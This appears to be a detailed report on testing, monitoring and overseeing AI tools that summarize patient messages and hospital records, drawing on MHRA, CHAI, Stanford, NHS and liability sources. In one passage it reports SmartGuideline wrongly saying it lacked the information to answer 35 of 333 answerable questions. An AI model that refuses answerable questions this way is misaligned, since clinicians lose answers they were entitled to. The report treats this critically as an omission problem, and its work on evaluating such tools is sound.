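The UK device regulator, the MHRA, discusses such limits in AI Airlock, its program for trying out rules on real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a meeting of clinicians, regulators and developers in February 2025. The participants suggested setting a maximum hallucination rate before approval and tracking it after launch through automated and human checks, with a record of the model version. They also wanted makers to disclose hallucination and omission rates, and wanted tools to be able to answer "insufficient information".

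Some participants sorted uses by risk, putting summarization in a "Caution Zone", which requires human supervision, and patient engagement in a "Safe Zone". A tool that tells a patient what her photo shows hardly belongs in the Safe Zone. None of this is MHRA policy, and the workshop set no maximum rate, so each clinic has to choose its own.

### A local test set

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises buyers to ask vendors how they tested the tool, how they checked it for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the setting where it will be used. The guidance gives no sample sizes.

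Consecutive patient messages from a few past weeks make a fair test sample, as long as they include those with vague wording or badly lit photos. The clinic should remove names and other identifying details, and should not show the cases to the vendor, who could tune the tool to them.

A second test set should contain deliberately difficult cases, such as a missing photo, a blurred one, purple nail polish, or a message that contradicts its picture. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* likewise calls for stress testing before live use, with images unlike the training data. The clinic should report results for the two sets separately, because a combined error rate would not show how often errors occur in ordinary use or in the difficult cases.

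Before anyone sees the tool's output, two clinicians should independently read each message, look at the photo and list the facts that a summary must contain. A third can settle disagreements. If all three find a photo unreadable, "unclear" is the correct answer.

### Scoring the summaries

Four scores cover most of what a clinic needs:

- **Factual recall** is the share of the required facts that the summary contains.
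- **Omission rate** is the share of the required facts that it leaves out.
- **Hallucination rate** is the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement.
- **Clinician rating** is a clinician's overall grade, often from 1 to 5.

In the sore-throat case, the required facts might be how long the pain has lasted, what the patient has taken, her son's illness, her reaction to penicillin and her question about antibiotics. The summary "Sore throat for five days with swollen tonsils. Patient asks whether she needs antibiotics" contains two of the five, so its factual recall is 40% and its omission rate is 60%. If the photo doesn't support "swollen tonsils", that claim also counts toward the hallucination rate.

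Recall and omission rate must add up to 100% if they are measured against the same list of facts. In the CLIPSyntel paper, Ghosh and colleagues report a recall of 81.8% and an omission rate of 22.2%, which add up to 104%, so the two scores can't rest on exactly the same count. The human-written reference summaries reached a recall of only 88.9%, so a clinic should take its required facts from the patient's message and photo, not from a reference summary.

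Clinicians rated CLIPSyntel's summaries 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for summaries made from text alone and 4.1 for human-written ones. Fluent writing raises such averages, which can hide a rare but dangerous error. Reviewers should separately count errors that could change the diagnosis, the treatment or its urgency.

#### One missing word

ROUGE is a family of automatic scores that measure how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

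Suppose the reference is "Sore throat for five days. No trouble breathing."

| Tool's summary | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sore throat for five days. Trouble breathing." | 7 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| "Throat pain for five days, breathing normally." | 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The first summary has lost the word "no" and describes a possible emergency, yet it scores far higher than a correct paraphrase.

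CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for summaries of hospital stays labels ROUGE "Acknowledge but do not recommend" because modern tools write their own sentences instead of copying them. It recommends DocLens, which splits summaries into separate facts and compares those, and PDQI-9, a nine-item form for rating notes. A clinician still has to check the findings against the photo.

#### A wrong condition with a good score

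The CLIPSyntel measure that does little to discourage guessing is called the multimodal fact capturing metric (MMFCM):

MMFCM = (correct facts + adjustment) / relevant facts

The adjustment is +2 for the right condition, +1 for a partly right one, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Suppose a message and photo contain ten relevant facts:

| Summary | Correct facts | Adjustment | MMFCM |
|---|---|---|---|
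| Names the wrong condition | 9 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Names no condition | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Names the right condition | 5 | +2 | 0.7 |

The summary that names the wrong condition scores higher, because naming a wrong condition lowers the score no more than leaving out one fact, and inventing symptoms doesn't lower it.

The printed algorithm is weaker still, because it subtracts the point only if the wrong condition is among the facts that the source and the summary share, and a wrong condition would seldom appear there. The paper's prose omits this restriction, so the evaluators may have applied the deduction by hand.

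The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A perfect summary of a message with *n* relevant facts scores 1 + 2/*n*, and the human-written summaries averaged 1.86. Either a typical message had only two or three relevant facts, or the evaluators calculated the score differently. If a vendor quotes an MMFCM score, a clinic should ask instead for the number of wrong conditions.

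### How many cases are enough

If a tool makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if no serious error appears in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a service that handles 1,000 queries a week would have about ten serious errors a week. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, which is more than most clinics can score before launch.

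The MHRA's hallucination workshop discussed SmartGuideline, a product that answers clinicians' questions from British medical guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, so by this rule its true rate could be as high as 0.9%. A general GPT model produced six in 80 tests, or 7.5%, so its true rate could be from roughly 3% to 15%. SmartGuideline looks safer in this respect.

But SmartGuideline also wrongly replied that it lacked the information to answer 35 of the 333 questions, while the GPT model never did. The developers later worked to reduce these refusals. A clinic that limits only hallucinations may end up with a tool that omits too much, so it needs a limit for omissions too.

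#### Separate samples for skin tone and language

Suppose 30 of the 300 test patients have dark skin. If the tool makes no serious errors in those 30 cases, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 10% on the serious error rate for that group, ten times the limit for the whole sample.

If the tool instead errs in 20% of these 30 cases and 5% of the other 270, the overall error rate is 6.5%, which is close to the rate for the majority. The same happens with messages that mix Hindi and English if only a few patients write that way.

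To reach the 1% limit for each group, the clinic needs about 300 cases from each. If it can't find that many, it can collect cases over a longer period or share them with other clinics, and meanwhile have a clinician read that group's messages without the summary. When it combines the groups' results, it should weight each group by its share of the inbox.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool summarizes real messages as they arrive, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see the output. This can reveal problems that tests on old cases miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 (no better than chance) in the silent run.

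The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these shifts, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. In a clinic, a new phone that saves photos in another format could cause such a shift.

The most useful part of a silent trial is checking the tool's output against what was clinically true of the patients, but many trials omit it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies and found that most reported technical scores, while far fewer made this check. There was no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial. For a summary tool, clinicians should compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' messages and photos, and with the examination findings for patients who came in.

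The scorers should work through the sample daily. If they find an abscess that normal care has missed, they have to tell the treating doctor at once, even though this interrupts the experiment.

English clinics can reuse the results of a silent run to help prepare the safety case required under DCB0160, as an NHS team did in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run can't show whether a tool saves work. It also can't show how well reviewers catch errors, because they never see the summaries.

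### Testing the reviewers

A planted-error test directly measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. The clinic takes old cases with correct summaries, inserts known errors into some of the summaries and has reviewers check them all on the screen they will use in practice. The errors should include omissions, lost negations and false photo findings, some of them serious. Reviewers should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not which summaries contain errors. The clinic should run the test in a copy of the system so that no planted error can reach a patient.

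A catch counts only if the reviewer fixes the planted error. The clinic should also count correct statements that reviewers wrongly change.

If reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 78%. They have failed if the clinic required 80%, but if it required 60%, the test is too small to show whether they met it. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 350 planted errors.

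The margin is even wider for each type of error. If reviewers catch seven of ten planted omissions, the true catch rate could be from about 40% to 89%. Results from the same reviewer are also not fully independent, so dividing 40 errors among eight reviewers gives more information about the clinic than giving all 40 to one.

Planting errors in half of the summaries would make the test quick, but reviewers would soon become unusually suspicious. If one summary in ten has a planted error, a test with 40 errors needs 400 summaries. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 13 hours in total, or 1 hour 40 minutes for each of eight reviewers.

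Participants in the MHRA's hallucination workshop complained that current risk frameworks ignore how well users detect hallucinations. A tool in CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) has this weakness. Its human oversight scale gives an AI system the lowest risk rating if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That rating is too low if the expert misses two of every three errors, so a clinic should base the rating on the measured share of errors its reviewers catch.

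### Launching in stages

CHAI's presentation recommends a small pilot after the silent run, then wider use, then an audit to decide whether to keep, refine or retire the system. A photo tool might start with two doctors at one site, with a second clinician checking every summary against the message and photo. If the tool stays within the limits for a few weeks, the clinic could add doctors and have the second clinician check only a random sample of summaries.

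During the pilot, some randomly chosen messages should go to the doctors without a summary. Otherwise the clinic can't tell whether the tool saves time or leads to better decisions. Doctors may work just as fast from the original messages, which would be a good reason not to launch the tool.

### Signals that mislead after launch

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise monitoring in proportion to risk, with more frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions than on those that help with documentation. A summary that interprets a photo needs the more frequent checks. They also suggest comparing outputs with known correct results and specifying in the contract who does the monitoring.

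The guidance leaves the choice of measures largely to the clinic, and CHAI's framework for summaries has headings for measures after launch with nothing filled in under them. Most systems can supply the following signals, each of which can mislead:

| Signal | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer edits | The drafts have improved | Reviewers read less carefully | Audit a random sample and repeat the planted-error test |
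| Shorter reviews | Reviewers know the screen better | They skip the message or the photo | Check whether they opened both, and whether the catch rate has fallen |
| Fewer rejected images | Patients send better photos | The tool interprets photos it should refuse | Have a clinician look at a sample of accepted photos |
| Few incident reports | Little goes wrong | Staff don't notice errors or don't report them | Look for emergency visits soon after a summary that suggested nothing urgent |

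The edit rate is the easiest measure to misread because it can fall either when the tool improves or when reviewers become less attentive. Suppose again that a service has 100 errors in 1,000 summaries, of which reviewers correct about 33. If a better model halves the errors, reviewers correct about 17 and miss 33. If the tool stays the same but reviewers become half as attentive, they also correct about 17 but miss 83.

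Review time is most informative at the extremes. A reviewer who approves the summary of a 300-word message after ten seconds can't have read the message. A long review time proves less, since the reviewer may have left the window open while answering the phone.

A rise in rejected images may follow a software update or come mainly from patients with older phones. The clinic should specify in advance what happens to rejected images, as *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends for unusable brain scans. Otherwise, a patient whose photo is too dark may wait longer than other patients.

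Incident reports often rise after staff training, which is usually a good sign. According to the MHRA's hallucination workshop, many clinicians may not know that Yellow Card, Britain's scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices, also accepts reports about software and AI. In the United States, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend recording AI errors and near misses the same way as other safety events, and sharing them without identifying details through an independent body such as a patient safety organization. If the tool is a regulated device, the FDA's reporting channels also apply.

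The Joint Commission now certifies hospitals for responsible use of AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that this certification assesses an organization's governance, not individual AI products. A certified hospital therefore still has to test its photo tool.

### Updates that require a new test

A vendor can replace a tool's model without changing anything on the screen. Joint Commission and CHAI therefore want vendors to tell clinics about updates that might require an unplanned check. The contract should require advance notice of these updates, a version number on every summary and a way to return to the previous version.

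MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* covers a second meeting, held in February 2026, on which changes to an AI device should trigger a new assessment by the regulator. Participants thought that extending a device's use from adults to children, or reducing human oversight, would likely trigger one. They also warned that several small updates can add up to a large change, and that a new screen layout can affect safety by changing how people use the output.

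*Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes experiments on synthetic data with an NHS tool that summarizes patient records. The team explored whether a maker could get approval in advance for certain changes, such as a newer language model or revised instructions, provided it compares performance before and after the change. Great Britain's device rules do not yet include this kind of advance approval.

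Whatever the regulator requires, the clinic should run its test set through the old and new versions and compare the results case by case. Suppose the new version corrects 15 old errors and introduces 12 new ones. It makes three fewer errors overall, but if one of the new errors is a missed allergy, the clinic may prefer to keep the old version. The clinic should also compare each update with the version it first approved, because small declines may add up over several updates. If an update changes the screen or the style of the summaries, the reviewers need a new planted-error test.

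### When to stop

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models. Clinics therefore have few examples to follow when they set thresholds for taking a tool out of use.

If even one summary hides an emergency and the patient waits because of it, the clinic should suspend the tool's ranking of messages that day and investigate. For more common errors, the limit has to allow for chance. If the clinic audits 50 random summaries a week and tolerates a 10% error rate, it would expect five errors a week at that rate, but some weeks will have seven or eight even if the underlying rate hasn't changed.

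If the limit is ten errors, a tool that still errs 10% of the time will reach it by chance in about one week in 40. A tool whose error rate has doubled to 20% will reach it in more than half of all weeks, so the clinic would usually notice within two or three weeks. These figures assume that the auditors find every error in the sample. If they miss some, the limit should be lower.

One named person should have the authority to switch off the photo interpretation without waiting for a committee. The doctors then work from the original messages and photos, so the clinic must have enough staff to do this for at least a few days. Someone also has to review the summaries made since the last acceptable audit, starting with any that involve a photo no clinician has opened.

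## How "support, not replace" guidance is carried out, and who answers for missed errors

Professional bodies widely agree that AI should support clinicians, not replace them. Their guidance usually makes the clinician responsible for the output but gives little detail on what to compare it with or how long to spend checking it. Hospitals and clinics decide that themselves. When a check misses an error, the clinician, her employer and the software's maker can each blame one of the others. Most of the practical experience so far comes from text-only tools, mainly ones that draft discharge summaries, the accounts of a hospital stay sent to the patient's family doctor.

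### What the guidance asks for

An instruction to check something is usable only if it specifies who checks, when, against what, and with how much time. In *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026), the Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors in Britain, says AI "must support – not replace – clinical judgement", but it asks others to supply the details. It recommends that regulators give clinicians clear guidance on when and how to use AI outputs, that developers explain how their algorithms work and what data they used for training, and that the NHS keep a central bank of approved tools.

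A clinic can't train a reviewer with this report because it leaves the review procedure to others. That choice is reasonable, since the college presents the report as an examination of a fast-changing technology, without definitive solutions.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) comes much closer to a procedure. The clinician who uses the tool should review its output promptly, "ideally during or at the completion of the patient interaction", correct any errors, save the version she has authorized, and label the record to show that AI was involved. She is also responsible for the record's completeness, so she has to look for omissions as well as false statements. The guide sets no minimum review time and includes no instruction to check the output against its source.

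That works for an AI scribe, because the clinician has just heard the patient and can compare the note with her memory. A doctor who opens a summary of a patient's message and photo has had no interaction with the patient, so she has to check the summary against the message and photo themselves. A clinic that adopts the Australian guide for such a tool should add an instruction to open both.

Most clinicians can't carry out some of the other duties the guide gives them. It tells them to confirm the evidence for a tool, ask the developer about the training data and watch for updates, though it warns that they may not be notified of these. It also acknowledges that clinicians mostly can't judge whether a foreign country's privacy standards match Australia's. The advice to use only tools their organization has authorized is more realistic, because it gives much of this work to people who can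 demand answers from a vendor.

The World Health Organization also recommends that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026).

Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that sets a more demanding standard. They argue that a clinician's involvement protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. The phrase "support, not replace" tends to obscure the fact that an employer or the system's maker has to supply most of these conditions.

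### Stanford's discharge summaries

Stanford researchers tested a tool called MedAgentBrief under favorable conditions for review. The reviewers were the hospital doctors responsible for the patients, who would otherwise have written the summaries themselves.

The primary report, *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries*, covers 384 discharges between August 1 and October 11, 2025. Each night, an AI tool running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary of each patient's stay from the admission note and daily progress notes. Doctors received the drafts by secure email every day and could use, edit or ignore them. The tool produced 1,274 drafts, more than three per patient.

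Doctors used AI text in 219 of the 384 discharge summaries (57%). *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the same pilot, reports that doctors used these drafts "with edits".

The doctors also gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, 11 as having some potential for mild harm, and one as likely to cause moderate harm. (The university's news article, Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), gives 21 for mild harm, but that would add up to 110 drafts.)

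In the moderate case, the draft correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that the first infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk, so even people who study the same text closely can disagree about how dangerous an omission is.

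These error rates may be too low. Doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the unused drafts made up 43% of discharges but 12% of the feedback. If doctors rejected some drafts because they were poor, the worst ones are largely missing from the count. The sample is also too small to rule out severe harm. Finding none in 100 drafts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which in a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year would mean up to about 300 dangerous drafts for reviewers to catch.

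#### Burnout and time

The average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, a statistically significant drop. A separate mental workload score hardly changed. Only ten doctors completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group working without the tool, so a quieter season or enthusiasm for something new could explain part of the improvement.

Doctors believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary. The electronic logs showed savings of 2.9 minutes at most, from 10.7 to 7.8, and two of the seven doctors with earlier data took longer than before. The researchers suspect that correcting a draft feels easier than writing one.

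The small saving is in one way good news, because if doctors had really saved ten minutes on a task that took less than eleven, they would have had under a minute to read and correct the draft. The logs can't show whether doctors reopened the notes during the seven minutes they didn't save.

April Liang, a Stanford hospital doctor and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anemia. But these are also the patients she knows least about, so she is least likely to notice an error or omission from memory.

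epocrates, a medical reference service, reports another warning from the researchers. If hospitals respond to the lighter load by expecting doctors to see more patients, the benefit could disappear. Time for checking would probably disappear with it, and that decision belongs to managers.

Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot and switched it off in April 2026, before its electronic records supplier introduced a similar tool. The pilot's results don't apply to the new tool, which needs its own test.

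### Discharge summaries in the NHS

The NHS is introducing a comparable tool that it intends to use nationally. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London developed it, and it runs on the Federated Data Platform, the NHS's shared system for hospital data. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that the hospital has used it since August 2025, but minutes in NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) say that in April 2026 the product had not yet reached its pilot stage. A leaked memo from March 31, reported in Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform*, includes the tool in plans for a wider rollout.

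The clinician selects a patient, sees the notes and the AI's draft, edits the text and signs it off before the letter goes to the patient and the family doctor. An earlier version the team demonstrated in September 2025 linked the draft to the clinical notes, according to NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025). The NHS has settled who reviews the draft, when, and against what, but how long the review takes depends on the clinician and her workload.

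Clinicians still write the sections on medication changes, what staff told the patient in person, and safety netting (advice about warning signs and when to seek help) themselves. This division is sensible because an error in any of these sections could hurt a patient within days.

#### What doctors objected to

The Royal College of General Practitioners, whose members receive these letters, wants an independent safety evaluation before the tool is used more widely. It wants the evaluation to include high-pressure settings and the NHS to publish the findings in full. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said it had received assurances that a human would sign off every summary as the final step, but it remained concerned about the speed of the rollout. In April, its representative also questioned whether general-purpose language models were suitable for clinical documents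 at all.

A representative of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, warned that clinicians might check less carefully as they got used to the tool. The project team agreed and plans to audit samples and add controls where review times or editing behavior look unsafe. Both signals are ambiguous, but monitoring them is better than assuming that clinicians have reviewed every summary they sign.

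The team reported time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no clinical safety problems in its audits. Those are the team's own findings, so they don't satisfy the request for an independent evaluation.

Imperial College London's separate study, *Could AI improve discharge summaries?*, gives some support to the general approach. It covers 1,294 real hospital stays, half with a summary by the older model GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who didn't know which was which would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

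At those rates, about 80 in every 1,000 AI drafts would need more than minor changes, compared with 300 in every 1,000 clinicians' summaries. That is a large improvement in the starting text, but it doesn't show whether a doctor at the end of a shift would recognize the 80. The researchers also found incorrect information in some AI summaries.

A representative of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, offered a different defense at the April meeting, arguing that clinicians who use AI tools outside any NHS controls pose the greater risk. This is a good reason to provide an approved tool, because the realistic alternative is often a doctor pasting notes into a public chatbot, but it doesn't show that this tool is safe enough.

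### The false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes an entry in the man's GP record, labelled "generated by Annie AI", from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

The entry didn't mention tonsillitis. According to the summary, he had come in with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses, all false. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

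Anima Health's product Annie suggests codes and a summary for the documents a practice receives, and a person has to review each one before the practice files it. This is the right time for review, because the text has not yet entered the record.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that the reviewer, a medical summariser, had also noticed the error and started to correct it, but was then distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Summarisers condense incoming letters for the record and usually aren't doctors.

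Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee replied that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee has the better argument, because anyone who handles documents all day will sometimes save the wrong version, and a safe system has to allow for that. Once a reviewer has changed a draft, the software could require explicit confirmation before filing the original. An ordinary address lookup could also have stopped the entry.

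By the Duke commentary's standard, the summariser evidently knew enough to see the mistake and had the authority to correct it, but lacked uninterrupted time and an interface that preserved the correction.

It is also somewhat unclear who should have been checking Annie's output. Nolan writes that a tool registered in Britain's lowest-risk device class, as Annie was, needs a clinician's review before anything enters the record, but Noble spoke only of "a human reviewer". British device law sets no general duty to approve each output, so a practice should check the maker's instructions for who must review it and make sure that person does so.

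#### How the error came to light

The day after the man opened the letter, he had a previously booked routine blood test. A nurse questioned the diagnosis, he said he wasn't diabetic, and they went through his record together. His answer exposed an error that the practice's filing process had missed.

That was lucky timing. The false entry had apparently already triggered the screening invitation, and an emergency doctor looking for his medicines might have relied on it next. The NHS employee pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not realize anything was wrong.

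The label on the entry made the error traceable but didn't stop the invitation, because a label only helps someone who is already suspicious. BMA policy requires AI-generated records to be clearly identifiable, and the Australian guide also calls for labels.

One case can't show how often reviews fail like this, but errors have also been found in other AI-written NHS records. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports findings by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. Stanciuc adds that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device, although NHS England wrote in 2025 that generative summarizing would probably qualify a scribe as one.

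### Whether "clinician in the loop" moves the blame

After the London error, the NHS's explanation focused on the summariser. In the *BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to this pattern in general, arguing that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe.

In one example, a doctor examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right.

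Suppose, for illustration, that doctors judge 100 lumps flagged by an AI to be harmless and are wrong about three. If they override every warning, they spare 97 patients a biopsy but miss three cancers, and in each of those three cases the AI's warning is evidence against the doctor. Few patients would sue over a biopsy that found nothing, so the legally safest course for a doctor is to agree with the AI, even though the doctors' own judgment is right 97% of the time.

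The same pressure affects summaries. If the tool reports an abscess that a doctor can't see, she is more open to blame if she deletes the words than if she leaves them in. If doctors keep every doubtful phrase for this reason, the record fills with findings that nobody believes.

There is good evidence that review is not a failsafe. Physicians in the main simulation of AI-drafted replies corrected only about a third of the faulty drafts, and in London a reviewer noticed the error but still failed to keep it out. Review that stops a third of errors is still worth having, but neither a tool's maker nor a clinic can treat it as the reason the tool is safe.

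The claim about shifting responsibility is harder to judge. Toro-Tobon and colleagues oversimplify the EU's position when they write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend clinician approval of AI outputs. The EU's AI Act requires makers to design for effective oversight but doesn't demand approval of each output. On paper, makers keep their duties however many clinicians are involved.

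Policy wording pushes responsibility toward the clinician. According to NHS England's minutes, clinicians "remain fully responsible" for the content of AI-drafted discharge summaries. NHS England is the tool's manufacturer, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, so the organization that describes clinicians as fully responsible also chose the models and designed the screen.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) similarly argues, from a lawyer's perspective, that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology". He adds that research shows physicians are poorly prepared for the task, and he wants standards that account for how much reviewers and situations vary.

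*Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, argues that a single reviewer can't easily detect harm that falls mainly on particular groups. A doctor who corrects one bad summary for a dark-skinned patient would have no way of knowing if the tool made the same error five times as often in such patients. Only a clinic or the tool's maker, by collecting results from many patients, could find that out. The article overstates its case when it calls human oversight more symbolic than protective, since reviewers do catch some errors.

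#### The case for keeping the clinician

Defenders of clinician review can reply that nobody else in the process knows the patient, and that the clinician can stop an error before it does harm. The London nurse, for example, could ask the man and learn that he had never had diabetes, which the software had no way to detect.

The argument is strongest when the reviewer has met the patient or can contact her, and weaker when a doctor with a full inbox reads a two-line summary about a stranger. The London summariser similarly worked from documents and had no patient to ask.

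*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) challenges the clinician's role, citing tests of medical reasoning in which AI alone did better than people using AI. The article acknowledges that such tests leave out much of clinical practice.

Patients, carers and the public also consistently stressed the importance of human oversight, according to the chairs' foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). That doesn't prove the oversight works, and they presumably expect the reviewer to do more than sign the summary.

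The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a clinician can have the power to stop any output without being responsible for errors she had no reasonable chance of seeing. Writing that distinction into rules and contracts is the difficult part.

### What the UK's National Commission recommended

The National Commission, chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. Its call for evidence had drawn 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the 73% figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

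The minutes of the National AI Commission's second meeting record that members saw the unclear law on AI liability as a significant obstacle to adoption. The Commission's final report warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the legal blame for a system that other people designed and control. The Commission's view is that professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage.

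The National Commission also concluded that professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI, as Bone (2026) reports in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*. It also recommended that the MHRA guide makers on human factors, the study of how people actually work with equipment. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in English health care and has begun an inquiry into scribes in hospitals, welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. The London practice needed this kind of guidance, because a human factors test would probably have included an interruption in the middle of a correction.

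#### Learner plates for new models

The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorization, under which the NHS could use a promising tool earlier than it can now, with close supervision, while makers and regulators gather evidence from real use. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain.

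This could be an improvement for photo tools, whose performance on patients' own pictures is hard to establish any other way. But its success depends heavily on the supervisor. A driving instructor watches one learner continuously and often has a second brake pedal, while a doctor who approves dozens of summaries between appointments has neither advantage. If early use is acceptable because a doctor reviews the summaries, the authorization should require the clinic to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and to give them enough time.

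#### What the government accepted

On October 6, 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the first steps:

- The MHRA will issue draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices.
- In 2027 it will consult on which AI tools count as devices and how to classify them.
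- The government will explore staged authorization.
- It will publish a full timetable by spring 2027.

The consultation on classification could matter most for summary tools. The NHS discharge tool and Annie were both registered in Class I, although Nolan reports that Anima was seeking the stricter Class IIa. A higher class would require an outside assessment before a product reaches reviewers. Accepting the recommendations has not yet changed any clinician's legal position.

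### Who would be liable

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the warning about liability sinks but called it disappointing that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best control or reduce a risk. It has an interest in this, since its members would face fewer claims if manufacturers faced more. Its complaint is still fair, because the omission leaves injured patients with an awkward choice.

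A patient can usually bring two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim against a doctor, a clinic or a maker, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim against a maker, the patient has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. It is uncertain whether Britain's 1987 law on defective products covers standalone software. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly includes software.

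If a product liability claim is doubtful, the patient's lawyer has good reason to focus on the clinician and her employer. The clinician's signature is already on the record, and proving that the maker was careless may require access to its tests and design decisions. Clinicians can therefore become a "liability sink" even though no law assigns them all the blame.

A reasonable argument for keeping some liability with the reviewer is that a doctor who could never be at fault for approving a false summary would have less reason to read it. But the AI's makers can correct an error for every patient at once, and they have less reason to do so if each mistake counts as a reviewer's failure. Dividing responsibility therefore makes more sense than giving all of it to either side.

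The table applies Medical Protection's principle to the woman with the sore throat. It shows who could have prevented each failure, but a court might not treat that as decisive.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The tool often reports swelling in photos of normal throats, and the vendor knew | The vendor | Fix the fault, or tell clinics the error rate |
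| The summary omits the penicillin reaction, and the screen doesn't show her message | The vendor and the clinic that approved the screen | Display the message beside the summary |
| The doctor has 20 seconds for each case | The clinic's managers | Schedule enough time, or switch the tool off |
| A new model performs worse, and nobody told the clinic | The vendor | Give notice and a chance to test the update |
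| The doctor corrects the text, but the software files the old version | The vendor | Block the unedited draft after a correction |
| The doctor has the time, the photo and the skill to judge it, but approves without looking | The doctor | Open the photo |
| The photo shows her son's throat, and nobody could tell | Possibly no one | Ask patients to confirm whose photo it is |

Only one row is mainly about the doctor's own care. In several others she might still be the person who signed the summary.

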